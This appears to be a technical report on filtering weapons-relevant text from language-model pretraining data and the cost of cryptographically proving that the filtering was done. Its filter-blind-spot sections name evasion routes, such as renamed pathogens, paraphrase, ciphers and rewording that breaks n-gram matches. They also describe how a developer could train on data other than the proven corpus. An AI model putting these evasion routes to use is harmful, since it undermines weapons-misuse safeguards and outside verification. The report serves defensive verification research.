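# Filter quality and proving cost when developers must prove they removed weapons-relevant training data

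## What a proof of filtering shows

Pretraining is the first stage in making a large language model. A developer collects an enormous body of text, mostly web pages, and adjusts the model until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. Some of that text is relevant to weapons, such as papers on how a virus becomes easier to transmit. A hazard filter is a program that removes training documents it classifies as useful for building weapons. Filtering is meant to make a model harder to misuse than one that saw such text and was only trained to refuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with proxy text, biology text that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge.

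An outsider normally has to take the developer's word that the filtering happened, because training data are trade secrets and a published list of the removed documents would help people seeking to build weapons find them. With a cryptographic proof, the developer can show that the filter ran without revealing the text. The computation this takes depends heavily on the filter, and the filters that need little computation to prove are not necessarily the ones that find hazardous text.

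### Filters and their errors

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous. A filter gives each document a score between 0 and 1 and removes every document that scores above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, it removes 1,200 documents, 900 of them hazardous. Its recall, the share of hazardous documents that it removes, is 90%. Its precision, the share of removed documents that are hazardous, is 75%. If the threshold is lowered to 0.01, the filter might remove 20,000 documents, 990 of them hazardous. Recall rises to 99% and precision drops to about 5%, because the filter catches 90 more hazardous documents but also removes 18,710 more harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and set the threshold of one of their filters at 0.0105.

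Four kinds of filter matter here.

- A keyword list searches for listed terms and acts when enough of them appear. The list in *Deep Ignorance* has 6,178 terms, and two hits are enough.
- N-gram matching looks for runs of *n* consecutive words that also occur in known hazardous documents, so it is good at catching copies.
- A linear classifier adds up one learned weight per word or word pair and compares the result with a threshold. The usual example is fastText, an open-source library from Facebook.
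- A neural classifier runs a transformer, the type of network behind language models themselves, over the text and outputs a probability of hazard.

Developers can also chain two filters into a cascade, in which a cheap first stage escalates suspicious documents to a costlier second stage.

### Commitments and proofs

A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a dataset or a filter. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) write in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that a commitment must be hiding, so that the fingerprint discloses nothing about the content, and binding, so that nobody can later pass off different content as the original.

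The usual way to commit to a corpus is with a Merkle tree. The developer runs each document through a hash function, which turns any text into a short, practically unique string. Mixing a secret random value into each document first stops outsiders from testing guesses about its contents. The developer then hashes these strings in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one string is left, the root. Publishing the root commits the developer to every document, since changing even a comma in one of them would change the root. To show that a particular document is in the tree, the developer needs only the sibling hashes on the path to the root, 29 of them for half a billion documents. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes such a tree for the smaller datasets used to adapt finished models. Each leaf also covers the example's source and licence, so the trainer can prove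 facts about the mix of data in use, such as that one category stays under a cap.

The developer, as the prover, makes the proof, and a verifier, perhaps a regulator, checks it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation on committed data gave a stated result and reveals nothing else about the data. The verifier will always accept an honest prover's proof of a true statement and has only a negligible chance of accepting a cheating prover's proof of a false one.

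### Why proving costs more than running

A processor only has to run a computation, but a prover also has to show that every intermediate value follows correctly from the ones before. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes this work as filling a large grid with numbers and then proving that they obey certain constraints. A constraint might require two cells to be equal, a row to satisfy a polynomial equation, or a value to appear in a fixed table. The proof step for this last kind is called a lookup.

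The arithmetic is modulo a large prime, where many everyday operations do not exist. For example, whole-number division of $a$ by $c$ is one machine instruction, but proving it takes an equation and several range checks. The prover supplies the quotient $b$ and the remainder $r$, proves that $a = bc + r$, and then uses lookups to prove that $0 \le r < c$. The computation needed for a proof grows with the size of the grid, the degree of the polynomials and the number of tables. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues warn that a poor choice of formulation and proof system can make proving a thousand times slower.

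The computation needed for a proof therefore depends on the number and kind of operations it covers. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) estimates how many constraints each kind needs in a general-purpose prover. The right-hand column, added here, shows where a hazard filter would use each kind.

| Operation | Constraints, estimated | Where a filter needs it |
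|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a 65,536-row table | 15 | Activation functions in a neural classifier |
| Multiply two numbers and add to a running total | 90 | Nearly all the work of a neural classifier |
| Divide | 200 | Normalisation in a neural classifier |
| Take an exponential | 250 | Attention and final probability in a neural classifier |
| Tie one value to a Merkle root, 30 levels up | 1,500 | Every filter, to show which document it read |

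Much of the 90 for a multiplication comes from reproducing a GPU's exact floating-point rounding. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) avoids this by rewriting the network in whole numbers, which it did for language models with about 30 billion parameters. Generating a proof then takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation being proved. The proof is not zero-knowledge, so it suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, the system behind Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), hides the weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for it. Both systems prove that a committed model produced a given answer. Running a neural classifier over a document is the same sort of computation, so a factor of 40 to 100 is a reasonable first guess for it. A keyword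 list involves no matrix products, so its overhead has to be worked out separately.

### The exact claim

Call the documents left after filtering the retained corpus, $d_1, \dots, d_N$. The developer publishes a Merkle root of the retained corpus and a commitment to a filter $f$, threshold included. The proof then establishes that the developer holds documents and a filter matching those two commitments, and that

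$$f(d_i) = \text{keep} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } N.$$

This claim covers only the documents that stayed in the training data, so removing extra documents never breaks it. A developer may drop a page because it is a duplicate, is badly written, or was flagged by a second, secret filter, and the proof still works. This spares the developer from having to commit to the raw data or prove anything about the discarded documents, which are the most sensitive ones. Poor precision is the developer's concern, since it removes useful training text but doesn't affect the claim.

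Because the proof is one-sided, the developer can also use a different filter in the proof from the one that cleaned the corpus. A developer could clean the corpus with a compute-intensive neural classifier and prove only that every surviving document passes a keyword list, provided that this is true. It usually isn't true in a cascade, because documents that the keyword list flags stay in the corpus if the neural classifier clears them. For a cascade, the developer therefore has to claim that each document passes either the first stage or the second, and the proof has to cover the second stage for every document that the first stage flagged.

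The proof does not show how well $f$ detects hazardous documents. A program that keeps every document is a valid $f$, so any corpus can pass. The filter in the example above has a recall of 90% and lets through 100 hazardous documents, and the proof is still valid with them in the corpus. If $f$ is secret, the verifier needs other evidence of its recall, such as a proven score on a labelled test set. If $f$ is public, anyone can measure its recall, but a dishonest developer can also reword or encode hazardous text until it passes.

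The other gap is whether the developer trained the model on that corpus alone. The claim covers only the corpus, so a developer could prove that a committed corpus is clean and then train on something else. Closing this gap takes a zero-knowledge proof of training, which *ZKBoost* (2026) defines for XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees. Anyone who can produce a valid proof must hold a dataset from which the stated algorithm yields the committed model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues combined proofs of training with proofs about the data. Their developer first proves that committed weights came from training on committed data, then proves the output of any audit function an outsider asks to have run on that data. But they did this for small image classifiers and a film recommender. In 2025 Balan and colleagues knew of no system that linked such proofs from raw data to finished model, and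 they identified data processing, the stage where filtering happens, as one that existing pipelines could not fully verify.

### A design that covers training too

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to do this for the largest models, and their design covers claims about data content. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash covering the training procedure, the Merkle root of the dataset, the model's starting weights and a list of promises. One promise could be that the fraction of the data flagged by a public classifier stays below a stated bound. During training, the developer's machines keep publishing Merkle roots of intermediate results, while an independent device on the network records fingerprints of the traffic between the machines. An auditor can pick steps at random and demand a proof that the committed data and procedure produced the recorded values. To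 check the promise about content, the auditor draws random documents, and the developer proves that each one belongs to the committed dataset and proves what the classifier outputs on it.

This statement is weaker than the one above because it allows some flagged documents and is based on a sample, but it connects the data to an actual training run.

The budget is about 2 to 10% of training cost for a $100 million run the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Most of that pays for determinism, which means the GPUs give bit-identical results when the developer repeats a step, as they ordinarily don't. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this part at 1.6 to 8.2% on a 7-billion-parameter model, and the rest of the budget is estimated.

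Proving a promise about hazardous text would probably cost more than this. The budget allows about $326,000 for answering the auditor's challenges. Checking a limit on total computing power costs even less, because cheating on it leaves large traces. A developer who secretly trains on ten times the committed data is caught with 99% probability after two random checks of the training inputs. By the same formula, catching a developer who adds only 0.1% takes about 4,600 checks for the same probability, and that 0.1% could include a great deal of virology text. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that claims about data content need denser sampling, closer to 500 challenges at full depth, which by their figures would cost about $7 million. Evaluating the classifier inside the proof adds a further expense that depends on the classifier.

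Nobody has built the system. Its designers think a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away and list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving a language model's backpropagation, the step that computes how to adjust the weights, in a GPU's native arithmetic. If that is infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

### The running example

The *Deep Ignorance* corpus is public, so costs can be calculated from real numbers. It consists of 500 billion tokens of English web text in 409,935,485 documents, followed by a final mixture of 50 billion tokens in 89,061,637 documents, with a higher share of scientific papers and instructions. The total is 550 billion tokens in about 499 million documents, or roughly 1,100 tokens per document.

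O'Brien and colleagues used it to train models with 6.9 billion parameters. One training run took about $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. They measured 558 trillion operations per second on each of their H100s (Nvidia data-centre GPUs), so one run takes about 15,600 H100-hours, or five days on 128 GPUs.

The early proofs look far too expensive at that scale. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues paid $108 to prove a copyright check on about a thousand flower photographs, or about 10 cents per image. At 10 cents per document, proving the filtering of the *Deep Ignorance* corpus would cost $50 million, about a hundred times the $476,000 compute contract that covered all the project's pretraining runs.

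A more useful yardstick is a share of the training compute. One percent is 156 H100-hours, or 1.1 milliseconds of GPU time per document. The general-purpose prover that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume handles about a million constraints per second on one GPU, so it could handle about 1,100 in that time, one for each token in the average document. That is too few even for the Merkle path of a single value. Proving a filter on every document for 1% of the training compute therefore requires a much faster, specialised prover. The alternative is a sampled proof, which covers only documents drawn at random after the developer has made the commitment.

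## How well each kind of filter finds weapons-relevant text

Measuring a filter's recall requires documents that experts have labelled as hazardous, and nobody publishes such a collection for real weapons text. The public evidence comes instead from proxy text, documents that language models wrote for the test, medical text and toxic text. Most of this evidence concerns keyword lists and neural classifiers. Researchers have used n-gram matching and linear classifiers mainly for other jobs, so these methods' recall on weapons text must mostly be inferred.

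### Building a keyword list

O'Brien and colleagues built their list from the papers behind WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions on the subjects that proxy text covers. The benchmark's makers collected 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects, used some to write the questions, and added 66,360 papers on general biology for contrast. O'Brien's team set some papers aside for testing and drew terms from the remaining 15,231 proxy papers in three steps.

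1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, extracted scientific terms from each paper. The prompt asked for terms that rarely occur outside scientific literature and excluded words that COVID-19 had made common, such as "pandemic" and "lockdown".
2. The same model then judged each term in isolation, and the team kept those it rated relevant to biological risk.
3. The team dropped terms that are too common in ordinary biology. A term stayed only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences.

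This left 6,178 terms. A random sample includes "filoviruses" (the family that includes Ebola), but also "bioinformatics", "memory b cells" and "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme laboratories commonly use to copy DNA. A single term like these is weak evidence that a document is weapons-relevant, which is presumably why the filter flags only documents with two or more. Even so, it flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main web corpus (about 35 million) and 9.36% of those in the final mixture (about 8 million).

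On papers with expert labels, the list had 98.02% recall and 58.28% precision. When the team added web pages to the test, recall was 98.21% and precision was 44.02%.

### What the 98% figure covers

A recall of 98% sounds close to perfect, but it matters which documents were in the test.

| Test documents | Proxy | Not proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with expert labels | 2,444 | 7,483 |
| Machine rewrites of such papers | 7,338 | 5,401 |
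| Web pages that the list had already flagged | 1,027 | 6,637 |

The proxy papers in the test come from the same collection as the papers that supplied the keywords. They cover the same fields in the same vocabulary, so the test shows that a keyword list made from one part of a collection also matches papers in the rest of it.

The rewrites don't widen the test much. Llama turned papers into articles, lectures and exams to imitate other forms in which the knowledge might appear online. But the prompts for articles and lectures included an instruction to keep all technical terminology, so most keywords probably remained. The first pair of figures seems to include these rewrites, because O'Brien and colleagues report an accuracy of 68.75%. At that recall and precision, accuracy would be about 69% for papers and rewrites together, but about 82% for the papers alone.

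The web pages can't reveal any misses at all, because the team sampled them from pages that the list had flagged. Recall on them is 100% by construction. The published numbers bear this out. In the first test, the list must have flagged about 9,588 of 9,782 proxy documents and 16,452 documents in total. Counting all 7,664 web pages as flagged gives

$$\text{recall} = \frac{9{,}588 + 1{,}027}{9{,}782 + 1{,}027} = 98.21\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{9{,}588 + 1{,}027}{16{,}452 + 7{,}664} = 44.02\%,$$

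which are exactly the published figures. So the small rise in recall comes from how the team chose the pages, and recall on ordinary web text is unknown.

That gap could be large. About 375 million documents in the main corpus had fewer than two listed terms and went into training without any further check. If one in 10,000 of them was proxy text, the list missed some 37,500 documents, more than the whole WMDP-Bio collection of proxy papers. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not measure their filters on the real corpora because labelling so much data is hard, but a rough estimate would be feasible. They had Llama label about 75,000 flagged pages. Labelling the same number of unflagged pages would turn up seven or eight proxy documents at a rate of one in 10,000, and about 75 at a rate of one in 1,000.

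The labels on flagged pages do say something about precision. Llama classified only 11.4% of them as proxy text, although its prompt told it to count borderline cases. On web text, then, the list's precision is probably nearer 11% than 44%. The reason is the base rate. If a share $p$ of documents is hazardous and a filter flags a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}.$$

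In the first test, $p$ was 43%, but on the web it is about 1%. The list flags only about 7.5% of harmless web pages, compared with 53% of the harmless test documents, many of which are biology papers. Harmless pages still make up almost nine-tenths of what it flags on the web because they far outnumber weapons-relevant ones. For the same reason, every filter in this section will have far lower precision on a real corpus than on a balanced test set.

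### The neural second stage

To cut these false alarms, O'Brien and colleagues trained a neural classifier to review the flagged documents. They started from ModernBERT-Large, a transformer with 395 million parameters that reads up to 8,192 tokens at once, and trained it further on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier scores longer documents in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

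Taken at face value, the threshold of 0.0105 means that a document stays only if the classifier is almost 99% sure it is harmless. The team chose this threshold because it removed about 5% of the final mixture. They also released a model trained on data filtered at a threshold of 0.5, which removed only 2.02% of the final mixture and 0.94% of the web corpus. They report no scores for that model.

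O'Brien and colleagues give no recall or precision for the classifier, either alone or after the list. They say only that it did better than two older networks, BERT and SciBERT, in early experiments. Their counts allow one check. If 11.4% of flagged web pages are proxy text, then proxy text makes up 0.96% of the web corpus, close to the 0.94% that the classifier removed at a threshold of 0.5. This isn't independent evidence, because the classifier learned partly from the same Llama labels.

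Both stages flagged some odd documents for removal. In random samples, the team found a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, a Wikipedia page on a basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, and a programmer's question about how to disguise source code. The team also found French translation exercises, and suspects that these confused the classifier because its training data were all in English.

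### Why the list alone is the "strong" filter

O'Brien and colleagues call the list by itself their strong filter and the version with a neural classifier their weak one. This seems backwards until one considers what the second stage can do. It can clear a document that the list flagged, but it never sees the documents that the list missed. The recall of a cascade is therefore

$$r_{\text{cascade}} = r_1 \times r_2,$$

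where $r_1$ is the recall of the first stage and $r_2$ is the share of the hazardous documents reaching the second stage that it removes. If the list catches 98% and the classifier removes 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%. A second stage can buy precision only, and it usually pays with some recall.

O'Brien and colleagues tested how much this mattered by training models on data filtered with every combination of the two filters on the web corpus and the final mixture.

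| Web corpus | Final mixture | Proxy score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| List only | List only | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| List only | Two-stage | 30.38% | 57.88% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 30.50% | 57.37% |
| Two-stage | List only | 30.97% | 56.22% |

The proxy score is the average of two tests based on WMDP-Bio, and random guessing scores 25%. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original benchmark, so the team had to clean it up first. One test uses the 868 questions left after the team removed those that three language models could all answer from the choices alone. The other hides the choices and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. The general score averages four standard benchmarks of knowledge and language.

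The list alone removed 67% of the proxy score above the 25% expected from guessing, and the two-stage filter removed 62%. That gap is too small to mean much, because repeated measurements of one model differ by about as much as the scores of the two filtered models do. The unfiltered model's score on the 868 questions appears as 42.97%, 43.20% and 43.55% in different parts of the paper.

The two-stage filter did better on the general score by 1.8 points. Most of that gain comes from one benchmark, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The team also refilled the final mixture with documents that the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of science steady, so these models trained on different data as well. Still, these results don't suggest that discarding a tenth of the corpus does much damage. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that removing too little is the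 more common problem.

They also take the near-chance proxy scores as a sign that recall was high enough. This is better evidence than the recall test, because a model could have learned the answers from any page in the corpus, flagged or not, and mostly it didn't. But the benchmark questions come from the same collection of papers as the keywords, so both could miss hazardous knowledge that the benchmark doesn't cover and that is written in words not on the keyword list. The models were also small and lightly trained, and a stronger model might learn more from the text that the filter missed.

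A filter's recall matters only for questions a model must answer without relevant text in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it well.

### Anthropic's comparison

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study done at Anthropic, compared how well several kinds of filter find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

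- String matching looked for names from a list of harmful entities and scored a document by their density.
- The linear classifier was a fastText model.
- "Holdout loss" used two language models, one of which had specialised in harmful text. If it predicted a document much better than the ordinary model did, the document probably resembled that text.
- A fine-tuned classifier was a small language model with further training on labelled examples.
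- A prompted classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with written instructions on what counts as harmful.

The team had no labelled documents, so they generated some. For harmful ones, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training answered weapons-related questions from WMDP. For harmless ones, the ordinary version answered chemistry and biology questions from a general exam benchmark. The team then computed each filter's F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $r$:

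$$F_1 = \frac{2Pr}{P + r}$$

The prompted classifier scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. FastText and holdout loss scored lower, but the post gives their scores only in a chart. The team didn't score string matching, because they had designed it to catch only a subset of the harms.

A filter's F1 score alone is little guide to its recall. A filter with 99% recall and 89.5% precision has an F1 score of 0.94, but a filter with 89.5% recall and 99% precision has the same score and misses about ten times as many hazardous documents.

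Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining corpus, so the team scanned the corpus with the fine-tuned classifier and tried adding the other methods to it. Filtering with the classifier alone lowered the resulting model's accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing about a third of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on harmless subjects did not drop significantly. Adding string matching brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents containing the names that string matching looks for.

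Adding the prompted classifier, which had scored best on the synthetic test, made the filter worse. The model scored slightly higher on weapons questions than it did with no filtering. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Real web pages differ from the synthetic documents, so the test may have measured the wrong skill. Harm may also be too nuanced to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn to recognize it from examples.

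The synthetic test looks easy because every document in it directly answers an exam question about either weapons or ordinary science. A real corpus contains toxicology papers, histories of weapons programmes and forum threads that are only partly about weapons. If the prompted classifier could override the fine-tuned one, as the description of a two-step filter suggests, then every hazardous page it wrongly cleared went back into the training data.

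A second stage did much worse here than in O'Brien and colleagues' work, possibly because of the threshold. Their second stage returned a document to the corpus only when the classifier was nearly certain it was harmless, whereas a prompted model that answers yes or no has no such threshold to guard against mistakes.

### Copies and paraphrases

N-gram matching can find only text that resembles something in a reference collection. The best evidence on how much resemblance it needs comes from benchmark decontamination, where developers remove test questions from training data so that models can't memorise the answers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models, describes a typical procedure. The developers store every run of eight tokens from the benchmarks in an index, then check each training document's runs against it. When a run matches, the software extends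 the match token by token and scores the overlap, giving rare runs more weight. According to the report, this will not find paraphrased or translated questions.

A little rewording can break a match. Changing every $n$th word in a passage of $L$ words leaves no run of $n$ words intact, so $\lfloor L/n \rfloor$ changes are enough. A 20-word sentence needs two changes if $n$ is 8 and one if $n$ is 13. A smaller $n$ is harder to evade but produces more accidental matches, so the *K2-Horizon* developers raised $n$ from the tool's default of five.

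Reports on other training sets describe the same limits. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) flags any document that shares 13 consecutive words with a test question, and warns that this does not rule out paraphrased copies. The flagged documents also include false alarms, since a document can share 13 words with a question without containing all of it. For *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a corpus in 36 languages, the developers searched the English originals before translating them, because a search for overlapping text can miss a translated question.

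Matching tolerates light editing. The pipeline in *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, first flags any text that shares eight consecutive tokens with a test question, then aligns the two texts to discard coincidental matches. It catches lightly paraphrased questions as long as one run of eight tokens survives. But heavier rewording is common in real corpora. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) looked for training documents with the same meaning as test questions and confirmed 1,150 matches for one programming benchmark alone, some of which gave the same task and solution in another programming language. It also surveyed the decontamination methods that major developers disclose and found that every method they named compares wording.

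This is a serious weakness in a hazard filter, because a laboratory method can appear in a paper, a thesis, a review and a textbook, each time in different words, whereas a benchmark question has one canonical wording. N-gram matching suits a narrower purpose, such as checking that copies of known documents are gone. These works study exam questions and none gives a recall figure, so n-gram matching can't be compared with the keyword list's 98%.

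### Linear against neural classifiers

A linear classifier does not account for how words fit together across longer passages. Instructions for making a toxin and for detecting it share most of their vocabulary, but a neural classifier can in principle use context to tell them apart. Anthropic's chart is the most direct comparison of how well the two classifiers work in practice on weapons text.

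FastText does well at a different task for which developers often use classifiers, picking out well-written or educational pages. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) reports that fastText is competitive with classifiers built on language models "under certain conditions" and needs far less compute. An LLM-based classifier would take about 6,000 GPU-hours to process 15 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025) cites an earlier finding that fastText with carefully chosen training data can do better than asking a language model whether a document is helpful. These results may not carry over to hazardous text, because style and quality show in the words used throughout a page, while hazard may depend on one paragraph.

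Simple word counts did less well in a comparison on harmful web text. In *Research on a hybrid LSTM-CNN-Attention model for text-based web content classification* (2025), a method based on weighted word counts reached an F1 of 0.61, against 0.81 for the transformer BERT. An older technique that gives each word a fixed list of numbers scored higher than both, at 0.87. The study is small and didn't isolate the difference between linear and neural classifiers.

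Neural classifiers vary widely in recall and precision. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) tested several on 1,680 short texts, 522 of them toxic. A large language model with a detailed prompt had 91% recall and 72% precision. HarmFormer, a smaller classifier meant for whole corpora, had 84% recall and 64% precision, and Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, had 55% recall and 82% precision. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), language models that judged single sentences often had recall above 85%, but their precision was often below 30%.

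These figures for toxicity probably don't apply to weapons-relevant text. Toxicity depends largely on tone and intent, and toxic text often uses everyday words, so a filter has to assess the meaning of the whole sentence. Technical text tends to use technical vocabulary, which makes it easier for keyword lists and linear classifiers to find.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes a 340-million-parameter classifier that detects requests to design toxins. After training on only 600 examples, it blocked 624 of 631 such requests (98.9% recall) with 99.5% precision. But these requests were short prompts with a single purpose, and the harmless examples were requests to design ordinary proteins. The errors came from requests whose intent was not clear from the text alone. Training documents are longer and usually state no intent.

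### How much errors weaken a filter

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, deliberately varied a filter's accuracy and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered data. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They measured the effect as a compute slowdown. A slowdown of 30 means that an unfiltered model matches the filtered model's performance on medical text with a thirtieth of the computation.

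One experiment flipped a random share of the labels from the study's best classifier. When the error rate was low, raising it slightly made filtering much less effective, but once it was high, further errors made little difference. Another experiment compared classifiers of different quality, each set to remove exactly 20% of tokens, and found that better classifiers filtered more effectively.

A poor classifier can still work if it errs toward removing too much. Rathi and Radford lowered the threshold so that the filter removed more and more text. An aggressive filter removes nearly all of the medical text and much of the harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from the harmless text that remains. Its performance is somewhat worse on all subjects. Similarly, the keyword list had a precision of perhaps 11% on the web, yet models trained on the filtered data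 had nearly unchanged general scores.

This remedy needs a corpus with text to spare and a model large enough to make up for the loss. It also works only if hazardous documents score at least a little higher than most harmless ones. Requiring one term from the keyword list instead of two would catch more documents, but a document with no listed terms would pass at any setting. Two filters with the same recall can also miss very different material. One that misses a random 5% of documents leaves a little text on every hazardous subject, while one that misses everything in a certain language or on a certain organism leaves all of that material in the corpus.

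Filters also miss text when they judge whole documents. Rathi and Radford's document-level classifier had an F1 of 0.94 on web pages and flagged 18% of them. Yet only 23% of pages had no medical text, so at least 59% passed the filter with some medical text in them. Removing individual tokens worked far better. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. Similarly, a list that counts hits and acts on two can catch a single hazardous paragraph in a long page, whereas Anthropic's density score, which averages over the page, would dilute it.

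Small neural classifiers can outperform larger ones. When Rathi and Radford classified individual tokens in web text, ModernBERT-Large reached an F1 of 0.81, while a pair of small models that they trained on educational web pages, with 122 million parameters between them, reached 0.88. Smaller networks also take less computation to prove, which helps developers who must prove such a filter. Rathi and Radford also found that a strong document classifier trained on labels from a weak one did worse than the weak one. Llama supplied about 30% of the training labels for the ModernBERT classifier of O'Brien and colleagues, so any consistent mistakes in those labels may well have passed into the filter.

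### Recall, precision and blind spots

All the recall figures for training documents come from text that was not written to evade a filter. Replacing a pathogen's name with an invented word will get a text past a keyword list, and past a linear classifier if enough of the telling words are gone. A neural classifier may recognise the subject from the rest of the passage, but probably not if the whole text is in cipher. The entries on coded wording below are therefore judgements based on how the filters work.

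| Filter | Recall and precision | Source and test text | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 98.0% and 58.3%; precision about 11% on web pages, recall there unknown | O'Brien and colleagues: biology papers and rewrites | Plain-language paraphrase, languages not on the list, code words |
| N-gram matching | No figures for hazardous text | *K2-Horizon* and others: benchmark questions | Paraphrase, translation, code words, anything outside the reference collection |
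| Linear classifier | No separate figures; F1 below 0.94 | Chen and colleagues: synthetic weapons text | Meaning that depends on context, languages missing from its training data, code words |
| Fine-tuned neural classifier | No separate figures; F1 0.94 | Chen and colleagues: synthetic weapons text | Short passages in long documents, languages missing from its training data, ciphers |
| Prompted neural classifier | No separate figures; F1 0.96, but worse in pretraining | Chen and colleagues: synthetic weapons text | Harm that the prompt fails to define, ciphers |
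| Cascade of list and neural classifier | No figures; recall no higher than the list's | O'Brien and colleagues: judged by the trained models only | Everything the list misses, plus whatever the classifier wrongly clears |

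## Proving a keyword or n-gram filter

One processor core could apply a keyword list to the whole *Deep Ignorance* corpus in a few hours. Proving that the filter ran takes more work. The proof must also show that the developer searched the same text that is in the retained corpus, and that the search didn't miss a term because of a capital letter or a line break. For each retained document, the prover goes through six steps.

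1. Hash the document's bytes inside the proof and show that the result is a leaf of the published Merkle tree.
2. Normalise the characters, so that "Ricin" and "RICIN" both become "ricin". The simplest way is a lookup in a table that pairs each character with its normalised form.
3. Find the word boundaries. "Pricing" contains "ricin", so a search that ignores boundaries would flag shopping pages. If normalisation turns every space, line break and punctuation mark into one separator character, the list can store each term with a separator on both sides.
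4. Search for every term on the list.
5. Count the matches with a running total.
6. Apply the rule. If two hits flag a document, a retained document must have a count $c$ of 0 or 1, which takes one equation to prove: $c(c-1) = 0$.

Counting matches and applying the filter's rule add very little to the work of proving. *Zombie* (Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that lets someone on a company network prove that their encrypted traffic obeys the company's rules without revealing the traffic to the company. Some rules flag two patterns that appear close together, such as a driving-licence number within 100 characters of the words "driving license". Once the prover has found the matches for each pattern, checking the distance between them adds about one constraint per character.

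A rule can also count distinct terms instead of total matches. If it removes every document with two or more distinct listed terms, a retained document contains at most one, so the prover can commit to that term and show that every match in the document is the same term.

### Why absence costs more than presence

A prover can show that a document contains a term by pointing to one occurrence, but to show that the term is absent, the prover has to account for every position where it could occur. *Reef* (Angel, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with an alphabet of *a*, *b* and *c*. The prover needs only two characters to prove that an *a* appears somewhere before a *b*, however long the document is, but needs every character to prove that there is no *c*.

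Reef is a system for proving that a committed text does or doesn't match a regular expression, a search pattern that can include wildcards. It skips the parts of a document that can't affect the answer. For a human chromosome of 32 million characters, it took 26 seconds to prove that a genetic variant was present and 14 seconds to prove that one was absent. The pattern specified where the variant would be, so the proof of absence had to cover only that place. Because a hazardous term can occur anywhere in a document, the 14-second figure is not a good estimate of the time needed to prove that a document doesn't contain one.

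The developer's claim covers only retained documents, so the developer has to show that each one has fewer than two hits in its entire text. Proving that a document deserved removal would take less work, because the developer could point to two listed terms and ignore the rest of the text.

Some other uses of the same technology are easier in this respect. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (2026) describes proving who sent an email, or that it contains certain fields, without revealing the whole message, and these are mostly claims about what is present.

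### One lookup per character

An Aho–Corasick automaton searches for all the terms on a list in a single pass. Each of its numbered states stands for the beginning of some term. *Efficient Zero Knowledge for Regular Language* (Raymond, Evers and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the words "this" and "hit". After the letters "thi", an "s" would complete "this". If a "t" comes instead, the last three letters are "hit", so the automaton moves to the state for "hit" and records a match without rereading earlier text.

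The developer can compute every possible move in advance and store each one as a table row containing the current state, the next character, the new state and whether the move completes a term. The prover commits to the state after each character and uses one lookup per character to show that each move is in the table. If none of those moves completes a term, the document contains no listed term. This lets the prover show that terms are absent by using lookups, which prove that rows are present in a table.

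The table is manageable for a list like the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The automaton needs at most one state per character in the list, plus a starting state. If the 6,178 terms average 12 characters, that is about 74,000 states. The table has one row for each combination of a state and one of the 256 possible byte values, or about 19 million rows. Solberg's Sable prover already uses a table of 67 million rows for its language models.

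The number of lookups does not depend on the number of terms. For fixed strings, Zhang and colleagues instead pack up to 31 characters into one large number and compare them all at once. This takes two constraints for each position in the text instead of three for every character in the term. The method is efficient for a single term, but 6,178 separate terms would take about 12,000 constraints per character of text.

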